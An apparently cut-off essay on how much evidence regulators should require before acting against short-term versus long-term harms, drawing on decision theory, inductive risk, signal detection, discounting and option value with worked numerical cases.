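# Evidential standards in regulation: strong evidence for short-term harms, plausible scenarios for long-term ones

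## What an evidential standard is, and the unequal standard in question

In regulation, an evidential standard is how strong the evidence of a harm must be before a regulator may act on it. Agencies for drugs, food, chemicals and road safety have long faced the question of how much evidence is enough, and governments now face it with artificial intelligence. Evidence of harm is rarely complete. A regulator may have to decide whether to act when a few users have fallen ill, a laboratory test is ambiguous, or a theory predicts damage that nobody has yet seen.

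The regulator can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is action against a harm that is not real, such as a ban on a safe food additive. A missed harm is a failure to act against a harm that is real. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a possible defect in an aircraft engine: grounding a sound aircraft causes a delay, while flying a defective one may kill everyone on board, so nearly everyone would accept the false alarm. People agree much less about chemicals. For a given body of evidence, a higher standard means fewer false alarms and more missed harms. Better evidence reduces both, but it takes time to gather, and the harm may occur in the meantime. The regulator therefore faces an evidence dilemma, a choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until action may come too late.

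Scientists treat a false alarm as a worse error than a missed effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever claims a new effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that shows what happens when a regulator adopts the same practice. Data pass through critical assessment into a "corpus", roughly the statements that a detailed textbook could make without reservation, and policy then draws on the corpus. If the first toxicological tests of a new substance give grounds for suspicion but no proof, the results rightly stay out of the corpus. But then they never reach the regulator, although they might have justified a cheap precaution. Hansson's model therefore also lets regulators use the data directly and strike their own balance between the two errors, without having to claim that the science is settled.

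### Standard, burden, risk and uncertainty

Courts have long set standards of this sort. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about confining a man indefinitely to a mental hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the two sides. It described three levels. In an ordinary dispute over money, a "preponderance of the evidence" is enough, and the parties share the risk about equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which places almost all the risk of error on society. "Clear and convincing" evidence lies in between, and the Court chose it for confinement in a mental hospital, partly because of the kind of question involved. A criminal court decides whether someone did a particular thing, while a court considering confinement must decide, among other things, whether someone is likely to be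 dangerous. The Court doubted that psychiatrists could ever establish that beyond a reasonable doubt. Similarly, regulators can never act on predictions if they require a level of proof that no prediction can meet.

At all three levels, the state would have carried the burden of proof. The burden determines which party must supply the evidence, and it can change independently of the standard, which determines how much evidence that party needs. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends a rule that shifts the burden to firms, requiring them to investigate the risks of what they sell and answer for its safety. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against serious harm before science has established it. A legislature could adopt Sachs's rule and require only modest evidence from firms. It could also leave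 the burden on the regulator and let the regulator meet that burden with a plausible worry, as the proposal at issue here does.

Decision theory also distinguishes choices "under risk", where the relevant probabilities are available, as with dice and coins, from choices "under uncertainty", where they are missing or only partly available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that almost all real decisions are strictly made under uncertainty, and that treating one as a decision under risk is a simplification, often a useful one. An engineer can safely make that simplification for a component with a long record of use, but much less safely for a new type of component. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes a regulator who knows only that the chance of catastrophe lies somewhere between 1% and 10% from one who cannot assign any probability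 at all.

A standard can be numerical only if the probability of harm can be estimated. The regulator can then compare that probability with an action threshold, written p*, above which acting is better than not acting. Without such an estimate, the standard has to describe the kind and quality of the evidence and how well a proposed mechanism fits what scientists already accept.

### The unequal standard

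Under the proposed standard, a regulator may act against a short-term harm only with strong evidence that the harm is real, but may act against a grave long-term harm on the basis of a plausible scenario. A scenario is plausible if it states how the harm would come about and fits accepted knowledge, even if nobody has established how probable the harm is.

Read literally, the rule sets no standard for long-term harms that are not grave. It applies the high standard to short-term harms even when they are grave, so a disaster expected next spring would need stronger evidence than the same disaster expected in 2080. It also does not mention the downsides of acting. Any defence of the rule has to fix these problems or explain them.

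The philosopher Henry Shue has worked out a position close to the second half of the proposal, with climate change in mind. Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, starts by conceding that uncertainty is often a good reason to hold back, since inaction avoids pointless sacrifice and avoids measures that make matters worse. He then gives three conditions that together suffice to require prompt action:

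- The possible loss is massive.
- The loss has what he calls "threshold likelihood": scientists understand the mechanism well, and they can observe the conditions for it building up.
- Prevention does not cost too much.

Once a case meets these conditions, Shue would disregard further questions of probability, because an unknown probability need not be small. If a loss would be terrible and might be likely, he argues, people should make it as improbable as they can at tolerable cost, unless compelling evidence shows that its probability is low.

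A plausible scenario needs only a mechanism consistent with accepted knowledge, but Shue requires a mechanism that scientists understand well and observations that the conditions for it are forming. He calls this his "anti-paranoia requirement". He also concludes that there is a duty to act, while the unequal standard only permits action. None of his three conditions refers to when the harm would occur.

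### Two cases

Two invented cases illustrate the differences. Let C be the cost of a measure and H the size of the harm, both measured in any common unit.

In Case A, some users say that a feature of a consumer product harms them within months of first use. People recover once they stop using it. Removing the feature costs C = 10, and the harm, if real, amounts to H = 20.

In Case B, a manufacturer uses a persistent substance, one that does not break down in soil or water. It could cause irreversible harm in 50 years through a proposed mechanism. Restricting it also costs C = 10, but H = 1,000, with no reduction for the delay.

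The set-up also includes e, the share of the harm that the measure prevents, and q, the chance that decisive evidence arrives while action still works. Both cases begin with e = 1, meaning the measure works completely, and leave q open. In Case A, q should be high, because the complaints come within months and a late remedy still helps. In Case B, q depends heavily on the gap between latency and the deadline for action. Latency is the delay between the cause of a harm and its appearance, here 50 years. The deadline for action is the last date at which a measure can still prevent the harm, and for a substance that accumulates it may fall decades before anyone is hurt. Shue makes the same point about climate, where the last chance to prevent a disaster can come decades or centuries before it begins.

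The unequal standard requires strong evidence in Case A but only a plausible scenario in Case B. Many people will find that sensible. But B differs from A in its date, size and permanence, so we can't tell from their agreement which of these differences their judgment depends on.

### Three versions of the proposal

The horizon version sets a lower bar for some harms because they are far in the future. Suppose the harm in Case B came next year and everything else stayed the same. The regulator would now need strong evidence before preventing the same loss of 1,000 at the same cost of 10, and it is hard to think of a reason why. Ordinary economic practice gives distant losses less weight, not more. An analyst who discounts future losses at 3% a year would count a loss of 1,000 in 50 years as about 228 today, which makes early action harder to justify. A defender might answer that a near harm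 soon yields evidence, so waiting for proof does little harm. That is often true, but the reason for the higher bar is then how quickly evidence comes and how much damage the wait allows, which would not support a higher bar for a near harm that is sudden and irreversible.

That answer already belongs to the features version, on which the bar drops because of great size, irreversibility and latency, properties that often accompany a long horizon. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues along these lines but treats the first two properties separately. Where a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its likelihood and magnitude, he would have them pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Where a catastrophe is possible, he recommends special precautions against the worst case. Shue's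 argument also fits the features version, since time matters in it only through the deadline for action. On this version a long horizon is at most a rough sign that the properties are present, because some grave and irreversible harms come quickly and some distant harms are minor or easy to repair.

The measures version sets the standard of evidence according to what the regulator proposes to do. Wansley's *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) works this out in detail for American agencies. To issue a rule, they must answer public comments, weigh costs against benefits and survive review in court, and each step takes information that they seldom have about a new technology. While they wait for it, the industry grows and gains the political strength to resist regulation. Wansley would keep those requirements for permanent rules, but would let an agency impose a temporary moratorium on the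 basis of a plausible and significant risk while it runs experiments. When the experiments end, the agency would have to start making a rule or lift the moratorium. *Addington* also supports accepting weaker evidence for a decision that will be reviewed. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to apply the criminal standard there partly because continuing professional review gives chances to correct a mistaken commitment.

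The measures version does not match the slogan about short-term and long-term harms. Wansley excludes risks that stay latent for decades, because the experiments would last too long for the moratorium to count as temporary, and he doubts that randomized experiments with catastrophic risks would be feasible or ethical. His low bar therefore suits something like Case A, where a few months of testing could settle the matter, but is of little use for Case B. A regulator persuaded by both the features version and the measures version would set a low bar for some short-term and some long-term harms, whereas the original proposal sets one only for long-term harms.

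### The opposite view

Others hold that present harms are documented and should come first, and that distant harms must be proven. Much of the recent argument for this concerns AI. In a commentary, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2024) complained that people preoccupied with hypothetical human extinction neglect AI systems already used in public administration, healthcare and hiring. CEPS wants concrete rules for those systems. Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, by contrast, opposed a Californian AI bill, SB 1047, because it would set a precedent for regulation based on "almost entirely speculative risks".

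The view combines a claim about priority with a claim about evidence. The claim about priority concerns how a legislature should spend limited time and money, and someone could put present harms first while accepting a low standard of evidence for distant ones. A commentary in Lawfare denies that legislatures even need to rank the harms, because each kind of AI harm mostly strengthens the case for regulating the technology as a whole. The claim about evidence is harder to dismiss, because people can imagine any number of disasters fifty years away, and nobody will be able to check most of them in time to correct a mistake. Shue concedes this when he urges people to be highly selective about which worries they take seriously.

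*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replies that too high a bar can defeat its own purpose, because some of the regulation it delays would have forced the relevant information into the open. A commentary in Lawfare holds that uncertainty alone should not rule out regulation, but allows that a technology's uncertain benefits may still outweigh its uncertain harms.

The unequal standard and its opposite differ less in the two cases than the rhetoric suggests. Both require good evidence in Case A. In Case B, the unequal standard would let the regulator act on the basis of the mechanism, while its opposite would require the regulator to wait for proof.

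### Horizon and certainty are independent

Proponents of both views tend to treat short-term harms as documented and long-term harms as speculative. This is often correct, but there are also speculative short-term harms and documented long-term ones. In the table, "certain" means that the evidence for the harm is strong, not that everyone exposed is harmed.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
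| Near | Injuries from early car airbags | Effect of self-driving cars on collisions, as of 2016 |
| Distant | Disease from smoking | Collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, as of 1978 |

Before airbags became common around 1990, engineers had tested them on dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor, and engineers then studied real accidents to reduce the number and severity of those injuries. In 2016, by contrast, Wansley reported that regulators did not know whether self-driving cars would raise or lower the collision rate, even though any extra collisions would have shown up on the road at once.

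Smoking is the clearest case of a long-term harm supported by strong evidence. The diseases it causes typically take decades to appear, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a smoker has about a 50% chance of dying earlier because of one of them. A regulator who applied the unequal standard based only on how long a harm takes to appear would require just a plausible scenario here, even though far better evidence is available.

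The evidence that the West Antarctic ice sheet would collapse grew over several decades, while the harm remained centuries away. In 1978 the glaciologist J. H. Mercer suggested that the first disastrous result of continued fossil fuel burning would probably be the loss of West Antarctica's ice. He had a mechanism but little other evidence. In 2007 the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, did not consider a collapse likely within the 21st century. Research published in 2014 persuaded Shue that the collapse was already irreversible and would probably unfold over the next 200 to 300 years, though one of the papers he relies on has the word "potentially" in its title. On Shue's reading, the deadline for action had passed before most people knew there was one.

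## How the costs of error set the evidence required

### The action threshold

A regulator who can estimate the probability of a harm can calculate how high it must be before action is worthwhile. Call that probability p. If the regulator does nothing, the expected loss is p × H. If the regulator acts, society pays C for certain and still suffers whatever part of the harm the measure fails to prevent, so the expected loss is C + p × (1 − e) × H. Action is better when the second figure is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

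p × e × H > C

The left side is the harm that the measure prevents on average. Dividing both sides by eH gives the action threshold:

p* = C / (eH)

With e = 1, the threshold in Case A is 10/20, or 0.5, so the regulator should remove the feature only if the harm is more likely than not. In Case B it is 10/1,000, so any probability above 1% justifies the restriction. A less effective measure requires a higher probability of harm. If each measure prevented only half the harm, the threshold would rise to 2% in Case B and 100% in Case A, where removing the feature would at best break even. As H grows, p* falls towards zero, which causes separate problems when someone proposes an enormous but very improbable disaster.

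The same threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. A false alarm wastes C. A missed harm costs eH − C, because preventing the harm would itself have cost C. The threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of both error costs:

p* = C / (C + (eH − C)) = C / (eH)

In Case A, a false alarm and a missed harm each cost 10, so the regulator needs a probability of 0.5 to act. In Case B, a false alarm costs 10 and a missed harm costs 990, so the threshold is 0.01. Forgetting to subtract C from the harm when calculating the cost of missing it would barely change the threshold in Case B, but would wrongly lower it from 0.5 to 0.33 in Case A.

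This second form comes from work on legal proof. In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan used decision theory to ask when a jury should convict. On his account, a juror should convict when the expected loss from convicting (the probability of innocence times the badness of convicting an innocent person) is smaller than the expected loss from acquitting (the probability of guilt times the badness of acquitting a guilty one). A juror who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, about 91%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which fits the "preponderance of the evidence" standard in ordinary disputes over money.

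MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Kaplan's article, *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, mention a rival view that jurors should seek the truth without considering utility. But a juror who cares only about the truth will still be unsure and have to decide how much doubt is too much. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether scientists are in the same position.

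### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that they are. His argument has four premises:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one may be mistaken.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
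4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, often in an ethical sense.

Scientists make value judgments as part of doing science, because how sure we need to be, Rudner wrote, "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". In his example, we should want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a machine stamped a batch of belt buckles properly.

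The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk." He held that values help determine how much support a hypothesis needs, but not whether a given piece of evidence supports it. How terrible a poisoning would be, for example, does not affect how likely a drug is to be poisonous.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that the costs of error matter at earlier stages of research as well as in the final verdict. Her examples come from experiments on whether dioxin, a widespread pollutant, causes cancer in laboratory animals. Toxicologists attribute extra tumours to dioxin only if the difference between dosed and undosed animals is statistically significant. A strict threshold for significance tends to make the resulting regulation too weak, and a lax one tends to make it too strong. Larger experiments would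 reduce both errors, but a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

The pathologists who examine the tissue face a similar choice. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a long-term study that became central to dioxin regulation. Pathologists have classified its slides of female rat livers at least three times, and their tumour counts differed. The first classification was for the original study, the second was for the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and another was done at the paper industry's request in 1990. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed and settled the classifications by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin regulation based on their results.

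A pathologist will understate the risk by classing every borderline growth as harmless, or overstate it by classing them all as cancer. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally make such errors fall evenly on dosed and undosed animals. It could not fully work here because livers from the two higher-dose groups, where most of the borderline growths were found, showed visible signs of poisoning.

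Scientists also disagreed about what the counts meant. Rats that received 10 or 100 nanograms of dioxin per kilogram of body weight each day developed more tumours, while those on 1 nanogram did not differ significantly from the undosed rats. Some scientists concluded that there is a safe dose. They pointed out that nearly all the cancerous livers at the higher doses showed signs of poisoning, which may have caused the cancers, and that liver poisoning generally occurs only above a certain dose. Others replied that a study with 50 rats in each group could not detect a 1% increase in cancer, which would matter greatly in a population of millions. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the United States.

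Both interpretations were plausible. Douglas argues that scientists who have to choose between them should consider what would happen if they chose wrongly, though she does not suggest that ethics can reveal which is true. She sees no need to consider the consequences where there is almost no uncertainty, or where errors would affect nobody outside the field.

### Jeffrey's reply

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise. He argued that scientists should say how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The action threshold suits this division of labour. A toxicologist estimates p, the regulator calculates C/(eH), and the toxicologist never has to weigh the cost of regulation against the harm of cancer.

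Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that to say a hypothesis has a probability of 5% is to accept a further hypothesis about that probability, which could also be wrong. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, finds this unpersuasive because uncertainty about a probability can be included in the probability itself. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9% can report 5%.

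Douglas's stronger answer is that even if scientists decline to accept a hypothesis, a pathologist still has to classify each liver before anyone can calculate a probability, and the regulator can't see how the borderline cases were classified. MacGillivray would have risk assessors use several models, test how much their results depend on uncertain inputs, and pass the full range of results to a formal decision analysis in which the values are explicit. In the dioxin case, the pathologists could have published one count that included every borderline growth and another that excluded them all, which would have exposed the choice and let the regulator weigh the consequences. This works well when scientists know which choices they are making, but it can't reveal an assumption that nobody has noticed, and a very wide range may give the regulator little guidance.

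Scholars also disagree about who has the right to make these judgments. MacGillivray doubts that scientists have any special moral expertise or political authority to set the balance between public health and industry. In many fields, official guidelines already prescribe significance levels and default models, and he thinks it makes more sense for the institutions that write them to weigh the errors. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, nevertheless defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, disagree and argue that bringing social values into judgments of scientific evidence would weaken the justification of the conclusions and could end scientific debates too early.

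This dispute affects regulators less than scientists. Jeffrey left the weighing of consequences to the people who act, and MacGillivray wants them to do it with explicit values. Uygun Tunç and Tunç likewise separate the evidence needed for a scientific conclusion from the evidence needed for a practical decision. Regulators make practical decisions, so the evidence they require can properly depend on the costs of error, whoever is right about scientists.

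### How well the evidence separates harmful from harmless cases

The action threshold sets how high p must be for a regulator to act, but not how much a particular test result should raise or lower p. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) recommend signal detection theory for working this out in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*. People already use this method to choose cut-offs in medical testing, weather forecasting and fraud detection.

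Suppose a laboratory test gives every substance a score. Harmful substances score higher on average, but the scores of the two groups overlap. Wherever the regulator puts the cut-off, some harmless substances will probably score above it and some harmful ones below. The test's discriminability, d′, measures how well it separates the two groups. It is the distance between their average scores divided by the spread within each group. A test with d′ = 0 is no better than tossing a coin. As d′ increases, the regulator can make both errors rarer.

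To place the cut-off, the regulator needs the likelihood ratio of a score, which is how many times more probable that score is if the substance is harmful than if it is harmless. The regulator should act when the likelihood ratio is greater than:

(share harmless / share harmful) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed harm)

The first fraction reflects the base rate, or how common harmful substances are before anyone runs the test. The second, C/(eH − C), is the action threshold expressed as odds. If the regulator combines the base rate with the likelihood ratio to obtain p, the condition is met exactly when p exceeds C/(eH). Kaplow (2024) argues that likelihood ratios can also clarify legal burdens of proof, although legal scholars have mostly discussed them for scientific evidence such as DNA tests.

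Base rates can change the cut-off a great deal. For tuberculosis, Kaivanto and Steel used an estimate from the medical literature that a false alarm costs 1/400 as much as a missed case, and assumed a test with d′ = 1. With the American base rate of 5 cases per 10,000 people, the best cut-off wrongly flags 1.6% of healthy people. In the Zambian province of Lusaka, with 87 cases per 10,000, the best cut-off wrongly flags 78%. The test and the costs are the same in both places, so the whole difference comes from how common the disease is.

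Suppose that one in ten of the products or substances under review is harmful. In Case A, the regulator needs a likelihood ratio above 9 × 10/10 = 9 to impose the restriction. In Case B, the threshold is 9 × 10/990, or about 0.09, so the regulator should impose the restriction even if the test result is ten times as likely for a safe product as for a harmful one. The table shows how often the regulator would act, assuming that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread.

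| | Weak test (d′ = 1) | Strong test (d′ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, if harmless | 0.35% | 1.3% |
| Case A, if harmful | 4.5% | 78% |
| Case B, if harmless | 97% | 24% |
| Case B, if harmful | 99.8% | 99% |

With the weak test, the regulator almost never acts in Case A and almost always acts in Case B, so the test result rarely changes the decision. The strong test changes many decisions in both cases. In Case B, it lets the regulator leave about three-quarters of the harmless substances alone while still restricting nearly all the harmful ones.

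In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) argues that if missing a harm would be sufficiently worse than raising a false alarm, the regulator should act almost regardless of the current evidence. If a false alarm would be sufficiently worse, the regulator should let an innovation proceed almost regardless of the evidence. Between these extremes, he recommends waiting and monitoring.

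Suppose a regulator acts "almost whatever the evidence shows" when it would restrict even 99% of harmless substances. The imbalance in costs needed to justify this depends on d′. On the assumptions behind the table, and after adjusting the costs for base rates, missed harms must outweigh false alarms by about 1.6 to 1 if d′ is 0.2, 17 to 1 if it is 1, and nearly 100,000 to 1 if it is 3. A modest imbalance can therefore justify precaution when the evidence is very weak, but only an extraordinary one can justify ignoring good evidence.

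Kaivanto adds that a credible risk of serious damage does not by itself put a case at the extreme. The regulator must first name a specific measure and consider all its drawbacks, including any new dangers it creates. When governments phased out CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer, manufacturers replaced them with substances that damaged it far less or not at all. But some of the substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, some were much more expensive, and they could add to global warming. Such drawbacks make a false alarm worse and a successful intervention less valuable, so the regulator needs stronger evidence.

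Base rates also complicate the case for requiring little evidence. A plausible scenario is likely to have a low d′, because an inventive person can often describe a mechanism of harm for a harmless technology as well as for a dangerous one. The decision then depends mainly on the base rate and the costs of error. If only one substance in 1,000 is harmful, the regulator in Case B needs a likelihood ratio of about 10 to get from 0.1% to the 1% action threshold. That is slightly more than Case A requires when one substance in ten is harmful.

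The usual 5% level of statistical significance also implies a view about the costs of error. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, trace it to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who recommended it in the 1920s as a convenient line. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, two other founders of modern statistics, wrote in 1933 that investigators should balance the two kinds of error to suit the problem. Kaivanto and Steel calculate that, for a test with d′ = 2 and with harmful and harmless cases equally common, the 5% level is best only if a false alarm is about 3.6 times as costly as a missed harm. In Case B a missed harm is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, so a regulator who applied the 5% level would be far too slow to act.

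### Probability and the weight of evidence

Two probability estimates can be equal but rest on very different amounts of evidence. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this amount the "weight" of the evidence and distinguished it from the probability. Suppose one medical implant has failed within a year in 50 of 1,000 patients, or 5%. Three engineers guess that a new, unused design will fail at the same rate. If each implant then failed in 10 of 100 new patients, the first estimate would barely change, but the second could nearly double.

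The action threshold treats both implants the same, because only p counts. That is correct if the regulator has to decide now and can't revisit the decision. By MacGillivray's reasoning, the 5% already reflects the engineers' doubts about their guess. But the regulator would still want to know how firm the figure is, and MacGillivray suggests that assessors report this separately, for instance by saying how much they expect new data to change their estimate. MacGillivray notes that the IPCC already reports confidence levels in its climate assessments.

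A regulator may have reason to require a minimum weight of evidence as well as a probability above p*. When the evidence is thin, an interested party can easily choose assumptions that put the estimate just above or just below the threshold, and outsiders will find it hard to prove those assumptions wrong. A minimum weight would give some protection against this.

Requiring a minimum weight of evidence would also favour inaction. A regulator who declines to act because the evidence is thin is relying on equally thin evidence that the product is safe. New products have the shortest records, so a minimum weight would tend to exempt the products regulators know least about. In Case B, the regulator would have to leave the substance alone even if the best available estimate of p were 30%, thirty times the threshold. It seems better to treat low weight as a reason to investigate and to distrust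 estimates close to p* than as a separate bar to action. Low weight may also be a reason to wait if better evidence is coming.

The unequal standard does not separate the probability of harm from the weight of the evidence. "Strong evidence" of a short-term harm normally implies that both are high, while a "plausible scenario" guarantees neither. Given the threshold in Case B, the regulator does not need a high probability there, but still needs some reason to think that p is above 1%. A mechanism that fits accepted knowledge does not always provide one.

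### Size and date

The costs of error justify requiring a probability fifty times as high in Case A as in Case B, but only because the harms differ in size. The threshold in Case B would still be 1% if the harm came next year, and the threshold in Case A would still be 50% if the harm came in 50 years. Discounting the harm in Case B at 3% a year would raise its threshold to about 4.4%.

The argument from inductive risk depends on how bad a mistake would be, regardless of when its effects appear. Kaivanto likewise derives his main result for a regulator who decides on a single date with the evidence then available, and he notes that acting can be right even when the regulator would learn nothing by waiting. p* does not depend on q, the chance that decisive evidence arrives while action still works.

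## Why timing matters: irreversible harm and the chance to learn first

The action threshold treats C and H as if they fell on the same day and the regulator had to decide at once. In practice, the cost of a precaution often comes decades before the loss it is meant to prevent, and the regulator can usually delay the decision until scientists know more.

### Discounting distant losses

Discounting future losses weakens the case for the unequal standard, because a distant harm must then be more probable to justify action. The table shows the effect on Case B at several yearly discount rates.

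| Discount rate per year | Present value of the harm | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 1.4% | 499 | 0.02 |
| 3% | 228 | 0.04 |
| 5.5% | 69 | 0.15 |
| 7% | 34 | 0.29 |

Economists often build the rate from a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher:

r = ρ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If our descendants are richer than us, losing a given sum will hurt them less, and few economists object to discounting for that reason. Economists disagree mainly about ρ, the discount applied to welfare itself merely because it comes later.

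Ramsey argued in 1928 that ρ should be zero because discounting later enjoyments is ethically indefensible. The philosopher Derek Parfit agreed that the date of an injury has no more moral importance than its location. In his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1%, only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Adding economic growth brought his overall discount rate to about 1.4%.

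William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the discount rate should match the returns people actually require on their investments, and used about 5.5%. He reasoned that a government that spends money on a precaution with a low return could have invested it elsewhere and left future people better off. This is a good argument if somebody really will invest the money for them and if money can make up for the harm, but it is much weaker for harm such as a poisoned aquifer that nobody can clean.

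Kenneth Arrow took a position between these. If ρ were zero, the present generation might have to save a very large share of its income for later ones, and he thought people could reasonably give their own generation some extra weight. Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the right discount rate also matters. If 1% and 7% are equally likely to be right, the harm in Case B is worth 608 or 34 today, with an average of 321. A single rate of about 2.3% gives that same average. This rate is well below the 4% midpoint, and the gap widens over longer periods.

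None of these positions gives a loss more weight because it is further away. At most, they give a distant harm the same weight as a near one. The exception is that people who expect their descendants to be poorer should use a negative g, which can make the whole discount rate negative. But that argument depends on their forecast and would apply to every future loss.

In his article on irreversible and catastrophic risks, Sunstein gives a political reason for special precautions. Politicians may delay without good reason when the burdens of a precaution come now and the benefits come long after they leave office. A rule that gives extra weight to distant harms could offset this bias by bringing regulators back to the correct threshold, but a lower threshold would overcorrect.

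### The value of waiting for evidence

Suppose the regulator in Case B can either restrict the substance now or leave it on the market while scientists study it. Restricting it now costs C for certain. The cost of waiting depends on what turns out to be true:

- If the substance is harmless, waiting costs nothing.
- If it is harmful and decisive evidence arrives in time, the regulator restricts it then and society pays C.
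- If it is harmful and the evidence does not arrive in time, society suffers H.

The chance of timely evidence is q, so the expected loss from waiting is p × (qC + (1 − q)H). Acting now is better when this is greater than C, which means:

p > C / (qC + (1 − q)H)

When q is zero, the threshold is C/H, as in the previous section. When q is 1, the threshold is also 1, because a regulator who is sure to learn the truth in time has no reason to act before learning it. As q increases from zero to 1, the threshold in Case B rises slowly at first and then very quickly.

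| Chance of timely evidence (q) | Threshold for acting now in Case B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 |

A 50% chance of learning in time therefore only doubles the threshold. A regulator who thinks the harm has a 5% probability should wait only if q, the chance of learning in time, is above about 0.81.

In Case A, evidence should come within months, but the product may injure people in the meantime. Suppose decisive evidence is certain to arrive after a harm of only 2. If the harm is real, waiting leads to a total loss of 12, made up of the harm of 2 and the loss of 10 from removing the feature. Acting now leads to a loss of 10. The regulator should therefore act now only if the probability of harm is above 10/12, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for a regulator who can't learn anything by waiting. This higher threshold is a good reason to require strong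 evidence in Case A.

The formula assumes that the measure prevents all the harm, no matter when the regulator adopts it, and that the evidence is decisive. If scientists wrongly clear one harmful substance in ten but never condemn a harmless one, the threshold in Case B at q = 0.9 falls from about 9% to about 5%, because waiting gives less protection.

The most important assumption is that C cannot be recovered once the regulator has acted. If society could recover all of C when the substance turned out to be safe, acting now would cost no more than waiting whenever evidence arrived in time. The threshold would then depend only on the cases in which evidence did not arrive in time, and it would return to 1% whatever the value of q. If society could recover half of C, the threshold at q = 0.9 would be about 5%. The chance to learn is therefore a reason to delay measures that are expensive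 to undo, but a much weaker reason to delay those that a regulator can lift cheaply.

### The deadline for action

The formula depends on whether the evidence comes before the deadline for action, not on when the harm occurs. Suppose that research on the substance in Case B has a 5% chance each year of settling the question. If the restriction works only if imposed within the next 5 years, q is about 0.23 and the threshold is about 1.3%. If it works when imposed at any time in the next 45 years, q is about 0.90 and the threshold is about 9%. The harm comes in 50 years in both versions, but the regulator needs a probability about seven times as high in the second.

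Regulators therefore have more reason to wait when a harm is distant and can still be prevented later. Engineers who suspect that a bridge will weaken in 50 years, and who could reinforce it at any time before then, have little reason to spend the money on the basis of a plausible scenario, and should inspect the bridge instead. By contrast, a regulator may have only a few days to stop the release of an organism that could spread through a river system within the year. Although this harm is near, waiting for strong evidence would remove any chance of preventing it.

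The formula also assumes that a regulator who decides to wait never acts without proof. A regulator who knows the deadline can do better by waiting until just before it and then acting on the available evidence. In Case B, with a 5% probability of harm and q = 0.5, restricting the substance now costs 10, and waiting for proof costs about 25 on average. Waiting until just before the deadline, and then restricting the substance unless scientists have cleared it, costs only about 5. But regulators seldom know the deadline this precisely, as the case of the West Antarctic ice sheet shows, and that uncertainty is a reason to act earlier.

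*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about climate policy. Waiting can be the best choice if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth more if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point.

### Option value

Economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open in the 1970s. In 1974, Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or log it, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann explain the reasoning with a two-period model.

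In one example that fits that model, logging now earns an immediate profit of 1. Its later effects are equally likely to be a gain of 6 or a loss of 4, and nobody can restore the forest. A planner who ignores the chance to learn counts the later effects as an average gain of 1. To this planner, logging now seems worth 2 and postponing it seems worth 1, so the planner cuts down the forest.

But suppose the planner will find out which outcome is true before the second period begins. Postponing is then worth 3, because the planner has a one in two chance of gaining 6 and can otherwise leave the trees alone. Logging now is still worth only 2, so it is better to wait. The information raises the value of postponing by 2, from 1 to 3. Arrow and Fisher called this increase quasi-option value.

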